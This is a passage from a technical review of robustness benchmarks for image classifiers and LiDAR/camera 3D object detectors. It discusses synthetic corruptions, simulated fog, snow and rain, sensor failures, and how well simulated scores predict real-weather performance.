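Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Real LiDAR scans already contain ranging errors and gaps where part of an object blocks the sensor's view of the rest, so a detector trained on them learns to handle imperfect points. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by training the same detector on cleaner and noisier scans. The two kinds of noise also have no common scale, since one changes brightness and the other changes position. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the noise strengths that the designers chose.

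The paper's own results on KITTI-C suggest that training data is only part of the explanation and that the detector's design also matters. PointPillars and Part-A² both use only LiDAR and were both trained on KITTI scans, but under Gaussian coordinate noise PointPillars lost 5% of its clean score for cars, while Part-A² lost 26%.

Among the fusion models, noisy images harm FUTR3D most, and noisy coordinates harm TransFusion most. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how heavily each model relies on each sensor. A second sensor helps less when both are noisy. When they added noise to both the images and the point clouds, the fusion model Focals Conv did worse than LiDAR-only detectors.

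### Adapting to the test images

ImageNet-C scores have improved from an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 to 19.6 for *DINOv3*. Better networks account for some of this improvement, but a model can also score well because it was exposed to similar corruptions before the test, or even during it.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, let networks adjust to the corrupted images while being tested. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using averages and variances recorded during training. Noise and blur shift those signals, so the recorded figures no longer fit. The team recomputed them from the corrupted images, without using the labels or changing the network's learned weights. For $n$ test images, the new average is

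$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}},$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The number $N$ sets how much weight the training figures keep.

ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 71.4 when the model was adapted to a single image, to 65.0 with eight images, and to 62.2 with all the images that shared a corruption and severity. The last figure matches the mCE of the much larger ResNeXt-101 without adaptation.

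Schneider and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications. A car in a hailstorm receives many images with the same corruption, so it is reasonable to let its model adapt to them. This argument holds for steady conditions, but adaptation brings almost no benefit when the corruption keeps changing. When the team shuffled the corruption types and severities, adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A brief disturbance of one object would also give the model little to adapt to.

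Adaptation also barely helped a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, whose mCE went from 51.7 to 51.6. A larger network with the same training got slightly worse. The team suggests that training on so much data already removes much of the shift that adaptation corrects.

### Training images that resemble the test

*Suppress and Diversify* describes data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that augmentation leaves a large loophole in the rule against training on the test corruptions.

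In the first experiment, networks were trained on small images with various alterations, none of which was motion blur, and then tested on motion-blurred images. Colour alterations did not help, but geometric ones such as shifting helped a lot, because the training method overlaid several altered copies of an image, and overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur.

To measure how similar an augmentation method was to a test corruption, the study recorded how each alteration changed a network's internal representation of an image, averaged over 100 images. The distance between the two was the distance from the corruption to the closest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the method. Across 512 augmentation methods, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error on the corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions but poor for brightness. The study used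 the closest sample instead of the average because a few similar training examples are enough to lower the error. When impulse noise was mixed into the training data, the error on it stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark, called ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept ten that were as unlike the ImageNet-C types as possible. They also matched the difficulty of the two benchmarks, so that a ResNet-50 with standard training had an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C̄.

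All the augmentation methods tested did worse on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, had an error of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on ImageNet-C̄, so its improvement over standard training shrank from almost nine points to about one. The combination of two broader methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, kept more than half of its improvement, with errors of 41.0% and 48.3%. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on ImageNet-C̄, which is evidence that its corruptions are not simply harder.

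*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses "specification overfitting" for the general problem of improving a metric at the expense of the requirement it stands for. Mintun and colleagues recommend that corruption benchmarks keep a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as researchers keep test images out of training. They say the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

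### Web images and LAION-C

Models trained on web images are exposed to similar corruptions even without augmentation. Li and colleagues also estimated this overlap using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two image collections differ in the statistics of their neural network representations. The distance from their collection of web images was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to LAION-C, their replacement benchmark.

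The six distortions in LAION-C rebuild the image as a mosaic, shift strips of it sideways, redraw it in short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other photos, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Models must choose among 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair.

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions are unfamiliar, or that they destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To find out which, its developers trained a large web-pretrained model on the distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the distorted images still contain much of the information. The experiment also shows how much training on the test distortions can raise a score. LAION-C is public, and its developers ask others not to train on it except for analysis.

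The best model in the published results, a version of the image network EVA, scored 67.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. In a laboratory test, 19 people who saw each image for 2.5 seconds averaged 47.0%, and the best of them scored 55.2%.

EVA's lead over people comes from the patches, shapes and checkerboards. On mosaics, the best person scored 58.0% and EVA 48.8%. At the highest level, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think models get some of these images right by using the visible background. A high score there does not necessarily mean the model recognised the object.

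ImageNet-C scores are still informative. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means they rank a pair of models in the same order about 83% of the time. A model that learned about blur from web photos does handle blur, so its ImageNet-C score is useful to anyone whose camera may go out of focus. The score is weaker evidence about corruptions that are rare on the web, which an attacker can choose to use.

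## Fog, rain, snow and sunlight

The remaining four corruption types in ImageNet-C are snow, frost, fog and brightness. A program can add these effects to a finished photograph. In LiDAR, fog can change which echo the sensor registers and therefore where the point lies, so researchers instead calculate how droplets or flakes affect each laser pulse.

### Weather effects in photographs

The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloudy texture blended into the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate it with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid by repeatedly averaging neighbouring values and adding ever smaller random offsets. Frost is a partly transparent picture of ice crystals laid over the photograph. Brightness imitates changes in daylight. ResNet-50 improved most over AlexNet on fog and brightness, with corruption errors of 66 and 57. It improved less on snow and frost, with errors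 of 78 and 75.

Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, but the texture does not vary with distance. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes such effects as favouring controlled variation over physical realism. Simulations for driving usually compute fog from depth, lighting and scene geometry, which an ordinary photograph does not record.

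*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, tunes its synthetic rain and snow to real photographs. It uses two image statistics for rain and two for snow that separate bad-weather pictures from clear ones. At every severity, the synthetic weather must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real weather on those statistics. This rules out effects that are far too strong or too weak, but it does not show that the models that cope best with synthetic rain also cope best with real rain.

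### One LiDAR pulse in fog

Robo3D and the suite by Dong and colleagues both simulate LiDAR fog with the method from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021). The method processes a clear-weather scan point by point.

Suppose a pulse hits a car at distance $R_0$, and the sensor recorded the echo in clear air with intensity $i$. Fog weakens the echo to

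$$i_{\text{car}} = i\,e^{-2\alpha R_0}.$$

The attenuation coefficient $\alpha$ measures how quickly the fog weakens light, and the factor of 2 accounts for the return trip. When visibility is about 50 m, $\alpha$ is 0.06 per metre, and the echo from a car 30 m away keeps less than 3% of its strength, while the echo from a car 10 m away keeps 30%. When visibility is 600 m, the echo from the car at 30 m keeps 74%.

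The droplets between the sensor and the car also send light back. Their echo weakens with distance, but it is weak right in front of the sensor too, where the receiver does not yet see the area that the laser lights up. The program calculates the fog's echo for every 10 cm along the beam and keeps the strongest value, $i_{\text{fog}}$, and its distance, $R_{\text{fog}}$. The simulated sensor records only the stronger of the two returns:

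$$\text{recorded return} = \begin{cases} \text{fog, near } R_{\text{fog}} & \text{if } i_{\text{fog}} > i_{\text{car}},\\ \text{car, at } R_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the signal returned by the fog is stronger than the one returned by the car, the point on the car disappears and a false point appears in the same direction, usually much closer. The program multiplies the false point's distance by a random factor between ½ and 2, because otherwise these points would form a circle around the sensor.

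The rule explains where false points appear in real scans. In one foggy scene from Hahner and colleagues, a hill rises on the left of the road and the right side is open. The false points appear only on the right, because the hill is close enough to return a stronger echo than the fog.

The model also assumes that every surface has the same reflectivity, so only the distance and the fog determine which return is recorded. A dark tyre and a shiny number plate at the same distance therefore lose their points together, although a real number plate might still reflect more light than the fog. Each input point also produces exactly one output point, so the simulated fog can move a point but cannot remove it, or add one where a beam hit nothing in clear weather.

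Another simplification is to assume that the strength of the fog's echo depends only on visibility, although droplet size also affects it. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated the echo from the droplet sizes instead. This put more fog points into the scans, and detection accuracy for cars fell by about 10% in strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface.

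### Snow, wet ground and sunlight

Snowflakes are bigger and sparser than fog droplets, so a pulse hits one only by chance. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) models the flakes as opaque spheres scattered around the sensor and calculates how much of each beam they block. The strongest echo again decides where the point goes. If the car's echo is strongest, the point stays in place but gets dimmer, and a beam that misses every flake is unchanged. The simulated snowfall goes up to 2.5 mm an hour, which the team gives as the top of the typical range. The lightest snow in *MultiCorrupt* is twice as heavy as that maximum.

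LISA is a common simulator for rain, and it also handles snow and fog. It places drops at random and compares each drop's echo with the object's echo.

Robo3D simulates wet ground but not falling rain. A thin layer of water reflects much of the pulse away from the sensor. Kong and colleagues identify the ground points, calculate how bright each would be under water, and delete those below the sensor's noise level. They leave all other points unchanged. The model therefore reproduces the dark gaps in a wet road but not the spray that Walz and colleagues measured behind other vehicles.

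To imitate strong sunlight, Dong and colleagues add strong Gaussian noise to the coordinates of points in the direction of the sun. This scatters the points but removes none, so the simulation does not reproduce the loss of faint echoes that glare causes in a real sensor. The affected direction is predictable, unlike that of a light someone aims at the sensor.

### Scores in simulated weather

The table gives results from Dong and colleagues, averaged over the five severities. The KITTI-C rows show AP for cars at moderate difficulty, and the nuScenes-C rows show mAP.

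| Benchmark | Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C | PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 84.39 | 52.35 | 51.58 | 79.47 | 79.91 |
| KITTI-C | PointPillars | LiDAR | 78.41 | 36.47 | 36.18 | 64.28 | 62.28 |
| KITTI-C | 3DSSD | LiDAR | 80.03 | 27.12 | 26.28 | 45.89 | 26.09 |
| KITTI-C | Focals Conv | Both | 85.88 | 34.77 | 41.30 | 44.55 | 80.97 |
| nuScenes-C | PointPillars | LiDAR | 27.69 | 27.57 | 27.71 | 24.49 | 23.71 |
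| nuScenes-C | CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.28 | 55.90 | 56.08 | 43.78 | 54.20 |
| nuScenes-C | FCOS3D | Camera | 23.86 | 2.01 | 13.00 | 13.53 | 17.20 |
| nuScenes-C | BEVFormer | Camera | 41.65 | 5.73 | 24.97 | 32.76 | 41.68 |
| nuScenes-C | BEVFusion | Both | 68.45 | 62.84 | 66.13 | 54.10 | 64.42 |

In simulated snow, PV-RCNN loses 38% of its clean score on KITTI-C, while CenterPoint loses only 6% on nuScenes-C. PointPillars, which was tested on both benchmarks, loses 53% on one and less than 1% on the other, so the detector design does not explain the difference.

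Dong and colleagues think the training data is the reason, since nuScenes includes rainy drives and detectors trained on it may have learned to handle rain. That explanation fits the LiDAR results for rain, and it could fit those for snow if rain and snow look similar in LiDAR data. It is harder to square with the results for camera-only detectors, which trained on the same rainy drives. FCOS3D, for example, loses 46% of its score in rain and 92% in snow.

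The scoring rules may also contribute. KITTI-C matches boxes by IoU and nuScenes-C by the distance between centres, so if a detector still finds the car but places the box badly, its score drops far more on KITTI-C. Training the same detector with and without the rainy drives would separate the two explanations.

Weather is difficult for fusion models because it degrades both sensors at once. The same droplets weaken the laser pulse and haze the photograph. Focals Conv is slightly better than PV-RCNN on clean data, but its AP in fog is 44.55, against 79.47 for PV-RCNN. When only the images are noisy, Focals Conv's AP stays above 80. On nuScenes-C, however, the fusion model BEVFusion stays ahead of CenterPoint in fog.

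Weather also covers the whole scene. Distance, surface and chance determine which points disappear, so fog that hides one car will normally affect everything else at that distance.

### Training on simulated weather, testing in real weather

Hahner and colleagues checked both of their simulations by adding simulated weather to the training data and testing on scenes with real weather. The test scenes come from Seeing Through Fog (STF), also known as DENSE, a dataset recorded in northern Europe.

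PV-RCNN, trained only on the clear STF scenes, had a car AP of 77.05 in clear weather, 70.17 in light fog and 46.00 in dense fog. Adding simulated fog to its training data raised the dense-fog score to 47.38. PointPillars improved more, from 35.23 to 39.14. In the snow tests, which used a stricter IoU threshold, PV-RCNN scored 45.36 in clear weather and 39.69 in heavy snowfall. Training with simulated snow and wet ground raised the heavy-snow score to 41.79, while training with simulated fog lowered it to 38.19.

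The simulations evidently capture some real effects that are specific to each kind of weather. But training on simulated fog recovered only 1.4 of the 31 points that PV-RCNN lost in dense fog. Data that helps in training may also make a poor benchmark, because a benchmark's scores in simulated weather need to predict scores in real weather.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reported that models which improved on synthetic corruptions also improved in real rain, snow and fog. Dong and colleagues likewise say that detectors perform consistently in simulated and real bad weather.

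*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests its title question for image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. It compares how models trained on clear street scenes score on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at severity 3, and on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. Across models, the correlation between the average synthetic score and the real score was 0.759.

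The correlation between synthetic and real performance varied much more for individual corruptions. It was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. The average score is therefore useful for choosing a generally robust model, but the synthetic fog score is a poor predictor of performance in real fog.

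For LiDAR, He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, report much worse results after testing KITTI-trained detectors on 442 foggy scenes from STF. PV-RCNN, the best of the older detectors in KITTI-C's simulated fog, scored 13.75, and Focals Conv scored 4.25. He, Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the gap between synthetic and real fog.

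However, moving to STF changed the roads and the test vehicle as well as the fog. Hahner and colleagues had earlier trained the same five LiDAR-only detectors on STF's own clear scenes and tested them in its dense fog, which helps to separate these effects. All figures in the table are AP for cars of moderate difficulty, with an IoU threshold of 0.7 in the simulated-fog column and 0.5 in the other two.

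| Detector | Simulated fog, trained on KITTI | Real fog, trained on KITTI | Real dense fog, trained on STF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 79.47 | 13.75 | 46.00 |
| SECOND | 74.10 | 30.46 | 42.99 |
| PointRCNN | 72.14 | 28.60 | 45.03 |
| Part-A² | 71.61 | 21.30 | 38.15 |
| PointPillars | 64.28 | 23.94 | 35.23 |

PV-RCNN does over three times as well in real fog when it is trained on clear scenes from the same dataset as the foggy ones, so much of the collapse probably comes from the change of dataset. The rankings also suggest this. The rank correlation between simulated-fog and real-fog scores is about −0.1 for the detectors trained on KITTI and 0.9 for those trained on STF. This comparison covers only five detectors, and the two sets of foggy scenes are not identical. Still, KITTI-C's fog seems to give a sensible ranking of detectors when a car's sensors and surroundings match the training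 data, though it greatly understates how much performance they lose in dense fog.

The same problem affects a test in real snow. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, trained PV-RCNN on separate sets of 4,000 scans and tested it on snowy drives from CADC, a Canadian dataset. Its AP for cars was 6.8 after training on clear KITTI scans, 28.4 after training on KITTI scans with simulated snow, and 47.9 after training on snowy CADC scans. The simulated snow closed about half of the gap. Some of the rest must come from the sensor and location, which the CADC training scans share with the test scans.

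*WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using one dataset, MSU-4S, with separate drives in summer, rain and snow. PV-RCNN++, a successor to PV-RCNN, was trained on the summer drives and scored 65.29 for cars in summer, 23.46 in snow and 20.93 in rain. Those are drops of 64% in snow and 68% in rain, compared with 38% and 39% for PV-RCNN in KITTI-C's simulated snow and rain. PV-RCNN++'s score for bicycles fell from 41.35 in summer to 2.38 in rain.

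They also added LISA's simulated weather to the training data. Simulated snow raised the mAP of another detector, Voxel R-CNN, in real snow from 24.33 to 31.97. Simulated rain slightly lowered PV-RCNN++'s mAP in real rain, from 21.40 to 20.19. Training on real rainy scans raised it to 25.42, even though the labels for those scans were only an earlier detector's predictions. The rain simulation apparently misses something the real scans contain, so a good score in simulated rain is weak evidence about performance in real rain.

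## Sensor failure and misalignment

A car's sensors can also fail in clear weather. Mud can cover a lens, a cable can drop data, or vibration can turn a camera slightly in its mount. These faults are simpler to simulate than fog because a program mostly has to delete, move or delay existing data.

### Cameras

RoboBEV, the camera benchmark by Xie and colleagues, simulates two kinds of camera failure. In a camera crash, two, four or five of the car's six cameras go blank and stay blank. With lost frames, each image disappears at random with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. On average, both remove the same share of images at each severity.

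Lost frames did more harm than crashed cameras to all 22 camera-only detector versions in the comparison. DETR3D kept 68% of its clean detection score (NDS) with crashed cameras and 62% with lost frames, and one version of the BEVerse detector kept 68% and 50%. Using earlier images does not reliably help. SOLOFusion, which combines images from several moments, kept 56% with a short history and 51% with a long one, though the long-history version still had the higher absolute score. A version that combines both histories kept 64%.

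The drop in accuracy also depends on which camera fails. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* presents a toolkit that turns nuScenes into a benchmark called nuScenes-R by, among other changes, removing either one camera or all except the front one. DETR3D's mAP fell from 34.9 to 29.1 without the front-right camera, to 23.9 without the back camera, and to 3.3 with only the front camera. To simulate dirty lenses, the toolkit's developers sprayed mud on a transparent film, placed it over a lens, and photographed it against a white background. They then cut out the mud spots and pasted them onto the test images. They varied the pattern by moving and rotating the film at random.

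### Missing LiDAR points

Dust and insects can stick to a LiDAR and block some of its beams. Robo3D, the LiDAR benchmark by Kong and colleagues, simulates this by deleting every point on randomly chosen beams. For the 32-beam nuScenes sensor, its settings from light to heavy are 24, 16 and 8. Kong and colleagues describe these as the numbers of beams dropped, but they are presumably the numbers kept, since dropping more beams makes the corruption heavier.

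Robo3D's cross-sensor corruption simulates moving a detector to a car with a sparser LiDAR. It removes whole beams and then keeps only every second point on the remaining beams. At the heaviest setting for nuScenes, roughly a fifth of the points remain. Robo3D tested five detectors on nuScenes, and all of them did worse under this corruption than under any of the other seven, keeping between 46% and 58% of their NDS on clean data.

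The pattern of the missing points can matter more than their number. In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns and colleagues deleted 70 to 90% of the points at random, and five fusion models kept 85 to 93% of their NDS. When they reduced the 32 beams to 16, 8 and 4, which removes fewer points on average, the same models kept only 63 to 79%. Random deletion usually leaves a few points on each object, whereas removing whole beams can delete every point on a small or distant object.

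Cutout, which Dong and colleagues use to imitate places that return no echo, such as a puddle, also removes points in clumps. According to the supplement to their paper (Dong, 2023), it removes 2 to 10 clumps of neighbouring points, each containing 2% of the scan, for a maximum of 20%. A separate corruption, density decrease, deletes 6 to 30% of the points at random. Although cutout removes fewer points on average, it lowered CenterPoint's mAP on nuScenes-C from 59.28 to 56.28, while density decrease lowered it only to 58.60. The drop under cutout is still small because a randomly placed hole usually misses most of the objects.

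Dark cars also leave gaps in the point cloud, because they reflect little of the laser's infrared light. Robo3D calls this incomplete echo and simulates it by deleting 75, 85 or 95% of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. Detectors kept 82 to 88% of their average precision on Robo3D's KITTI-C and about 70% of their NDS on its nuScenes-C. Pedestrians keep their points, which raises both averages.

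The nuScenes-R toolkit has a harsher version, in which each object has a 50% chance of losing all its points. This halved CenterPoint's mAP, from 56.8 to 28.4. A LiDAR-only detector could hardly do better, because it has no data on about half of the objects.

The same limit applies to tests that remove part of a LiDAR's field of view. Obstructions can block part of the view, and some production cars have only a front-facing LiDAR. The toolkit keeps only the points within 90 or 60 degrees of straight ahead, or removes every point. CenterPoint kept 41% of its clean mAP with the front half of the scan and 27% with the front third. On Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C, which uses five sizes of gap, CenterPoint's mAP was 20.84. These low scores mainly reflect how much of the scene the benchmark hid, since the hidden objects still count as misses.

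### Crosstalk

When several cars with LiDARs share a road, one sensor can pick up another's pulses and record points at false distances. To simulate this crosstalk, Dong and colleagues choose a small random subset of the points and add strong Gaussian noise to their positions:

$$\mathbf{p}' = \begin{cases} \mathbf{p} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} & \text{if } \mathbf{p} \text{ is in the subset},\\ \mathbf{p} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

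The subset contains 0.4 to 2% of the points, depending on severity, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 m. CenterPoint's mAP falls only from 59.28 to 56.64.

The effect is small because nearly all the points stay in place. At the highest severity, a car with 100 points keeps about 98 of them, and a distant pedestrian with ten points has an 82% chance of keeping all ten. The displaced points also do little harm elsewhere. The program draws each displacement separately, so these points scatter over the scene and rarely form a car-like shape.

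Results from Robo3D fit this explanation. The detector SECOND kept 98% of its average precision on Robo3D's KITTI-C, where at most 1% of the points move. A version of SECOND kept 84% of its NDS on Robo3D's nuScenes-C, where 3 to 12% move. The two benchmarks also use different sensors and scores, so the share of moved points may not explain the whole difference.

Some models are much more sensitive to stray points than others. On Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, 3DSSD's AP for cars fell from 80.03 to 46.49 under crosstalk, while SECOND's fell from 81.59 to 80.24. A likely reason is that 3DSSD works from a sample of the points and tends to select isolated ones. The segmentation model GFNet also lost 73% of its score on KITTI scans in which at most 1% of the points had moved.

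The simulation also spreads the noise more evenly than real crosstalk would. Kong and colleagues describe the real effect as false points in the area between the sensors, but their program and that of Dong and colleagues both pick points from the whole scan. A dense group of false points in one place could do more damage than the same number scattered around the car.

### Errors in motion compensation

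The nuScenes LiDAR takes a twentieth of a second to turn once, and in that time a car at 50 km/h moves about 0.7 m. The first and last points of a scan therefore come from different positions. Software corrects for this by converting each point to a common frame of reference:

$$\mathbf{p}' = \mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{t}.$$

The rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and shift $\mathbf{t}$ come from the car's estimate of its own movement. If the estimate is wrong, the correction distorts the scan. Dong and colleagues simulate this error by adding small Gaussian noise to $\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{t}$.

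CenterPoint's mAP falls by 81% to 11.02, its worst result for any corruption in the suite. The displacement caused by a rotation error grows with distance, and an error of one degree moves a point 50 m away by almost 0.9 m. Dong and colleagues attribute the losses to the large distortion of the point cloud.

Whether neighbouring points move together seems to matter. Robo3D models the car's movement more simply, by giving every point its own random offset. On nuScenes, those offsets have standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 m, and five detectors kept 82 to 91% of their NDS. Independent errors partly cancel out over the surface of a car, but a wrong rotation or shift does not. NDS is usually more forgiving than the mAP used for the other result, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

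### Misalignment between camera and LiDAR

Fusion models have to match LiDAR points to camera pixels. They do this with a calibration matrix for each camera, which converts positions from the LiDAR's frame of reference to the camera's, again with a rotation and a shift. Calibration becomes inaccurate over time, and Dong and colleagues note that the team behind ONCE, another driving dataset, had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day.

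Dong and colleagues add random noise to the calibration matrices to simulate spatial misalignment. The nuScenes-R toolkit perturbs each camera's matrix independently, with rotations of 1 to 5 degrees and shifts of 0.5 to 1 cm. At 30 m, a rotation of one degree displaces a point by about half a metre, far more than the largest shift of 1 cm.

The measured harm from spatial misalignment varies widely between benchmarks. On Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C, all three fusion models lost less than 1% of their mAP. On KITTI-C, Focals Conv's score fell from 85.88 to 43.01 and EPNet's from 82.72 to 35.14. The models' designs may explain part of the difference. Focals Conv and EPNet attach image information to individual LiDAR points, so a misplaced point gets information from the wrong part of the image. On nuScenes-R, PointAugmenting, which works in a similar way, lost 7%, compared with less than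 1% for TransFusion. The stricter box matching on KITTI-C may also contribute.

The rotations in *MultiCorrupt* are only 1, 2 or 3 degrees and affect 20, 40 or 60% of the data, yet TransFusion lost 31% of its NDS there, far more than on the other two nuScenes benchmarks. Beemelmanns and colleagues list spatial misalignment among the disturbances of the LiDAR data, so the program may rotate the point cloud itself. If it does, and the reference boxes stay put, even a perfect LiDAR detector will misplace its boxes, by about 1.6 m for a car 30 m away at the highest setting. Noise on a camera's calibration would not cause this error, because it leaves the point cloud correct.

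Temporal misalignment occurs when one sensor's data arrive late or freeze. Benchmarks simulate it by holding one input at an earlier frame while the other advances. On nuScenes-C, the three fusion models lose between 20% and 34% of their mAP under this corruption. The nuScenes-R toolkit tests each sensor separately by freezing half of its frames. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 33.4 when the LiDAR froze and to 65.9 when the cameras froze.

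In tests with the toolkit at nine shares of stuck frames, both scattered and in unbroken runs, scores fell linearly as the share grew. MSC-Bench, by Hao and colleagues, freezes 20, 40 or 60% of frames, and scores held steady at the first two levels but dropped sharply at the third. The two patterns are hard to reconcile, and testing at a single severity level could misrepresent either.

### Random and fixed variables

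Each simulation fixes some variables and leaves others to a random number generator. The table shows one implementation of each corruption.

| Corruption | Benchmark | Random | Fixed at each severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost frames | RoboBEV | Which images disappear | Probability of loss |
| Missing beams | Robo3D | Which beams | Number of beams |
| Cutout | nuScenes-C (Dong) | Position of the holes | Number of holes, points per hole |
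| Crosstalk | nuScenes-C (Dong) | Which points, how each one moves | Share of points, spread of the noise |
| Incomplete echo | Robo3D | Which points on each object | Object classes, share of points |
| Object failure | nuScenes-R | Which objects | Probability of 50% |
| Lost field of view | nuScenes-R | Nothing | Sector that remains |
| Motion compensation | nuScenes-C (Dong) | Errors in rotation and shift | Spread of the errors |
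| Spatial misalignment | MultiCorrupt | Which samples | Angle, share of samples |
| Temporal misalignment | MultiCorrupt | Which frames | Probability of freezing |

As with image noise, the random draws do not depend on the detector or on what the vehicle is about to do. Incomplete echo and object failure use the positions of objects, but they apply in the same way to a parked car at the edge of the scene and a car in the vehicle's path.

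### Fusion models with one failed sensor

The table compares CenterPoint with three fusion models on Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C. All figures are mAP in percent, averaged over five severities.

| Corruption | CenterPoint | FUTR3D | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.28 | 64.17 | 66.38 | 68.45 |
| Density decrease | 58.60 | 63.72 | 65.77 | 67.79 |
| Crosstalk | 56.64 | 62.66 | 64.67 | 67.32 |
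| Cutout | 56.28 | 62.25 | 63.66 | 66.18 |
| Lost field of view | 20.84 | 26.32 | 24.63 | 27.17 |
| Motion compensation | 11.02 | 31.87 | 9.01 | 27.57 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | 63.77 | 66.22 | 68.39 |
| Temporal misalignment | – | 51.43 | 43.65 | 49.02 |

Dong and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness to image corruption and robustness to point-cloud corruption. Averaged over three kinds of image noise, FUTR3D lost 12.9% of its clean mAP, BEVFusion 5.3% and TransFusion 2.5%. With motion-compensation errors, the order reversed, and FUTR3D lost 50%, BEVFusion 60% and TransFusion 86%. One would expect this reversal if the models rely on the two sensors to different degrees.

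Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and the trade-off almost disappears when the LiDAR loses part of its view. In that case FUTR3D, the model most sensitive to image noise, loses 59% of its mAP, almost as much as TransFusion, which loses 63%. Relying more on images apparently does not enable a model to find objects from images alone.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* reaches a more negative conclusion, that most fusion methods fail when the LiDAR is disrupted. With no LiDAR points, TransFusion, MVX-Net and PointAugmenting scored an mAP of 0, even though all six cameras were working. With only the front half of the scan, TransFusion kept 44% of its mAP, barely more than the 41% kept by CenterPoint, which uses no cameras. When half of the objects lost their points, TransFusion's mAP fell by about half, so it detected almost none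 of those objects from the camera images.

Camera failures did much less damage than LiDAR failures. Averaged over the camera faults in nuScenes-R, TransFusion kept 98% of its mAP, PointAugmenting 87% and MVX-Net 73%. Averaged over the LiDAR faults, all three kept between 43% and 47%. These results are more one-sided than the trade-off Dong and colleagues found, where models that did worse when one sensor was corrupted did better when the other was.

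Xie and colleagues confirm that fusion models depend more on LiDAR than on cameras. Because their fusion models produced nothing useful without LiDAR points, they kept the points in a 90-degree sector in front of the car and removed the rest. This lowered BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5 to 7.9. A version trained only on camera images scored 35.6, so the images contained enough information to do far better. Blanking all the cameras instead lowered BEVFusion's mAP only to 62.5, slightly below the 64.7 of a version trained only on LiDAR.

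These findings are consistent with Dong and colleagues' conclusion that fusion models are more robust. Most of the LiDAR corruptions in their suite leave points on nearly every object, and fusion models do well under these corruptions. The toolkit's LiDAR tests, by contrast, remove or freeze the data for whole objects or large parts of the scene. A suite with more tests of that kind would give fusion models a worse average.

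### Failures of both sensors

MSC-Bench tests what happens when the camera and lidar fail at once. Six of its 16 corruption types combine a camera fault (a crash or lost frames) with a lidar fault (a cross-sensor change, crosstalk or incomplete echo). Five more, such as fog and misalignment, also affect both sensors or the link between them.

Hao and colleagues found that camera crash, lost frames and incomplete echo each had little effect on six fusion detectors. Combining incomplete echo with either camera fault made the detectors perform substantially worse, probably because each sensor had been making up for the other's gaps. In the nuScenes-R results, by contrast, cameras barely helped with objects that the LiDAR had missed. The difference may arise because incomplete echo leaves 5 to 25% of an object's points, while object failure leaves none. Images may help a fusion model recognise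 an object from a few points without enabling it to find one that has no points.

The cross-sensor change was severe by itself, and the pairs that included it were among the worst. This agrees with *MultiCorrupt*, where reducing the number of beams harmed all five models far more than missing cameras did. MSC-Bench also tests four models that map lane dividers, road edges and crossings. Snow harmed these models most, cutting their mAP from 62–74 to 19–24.

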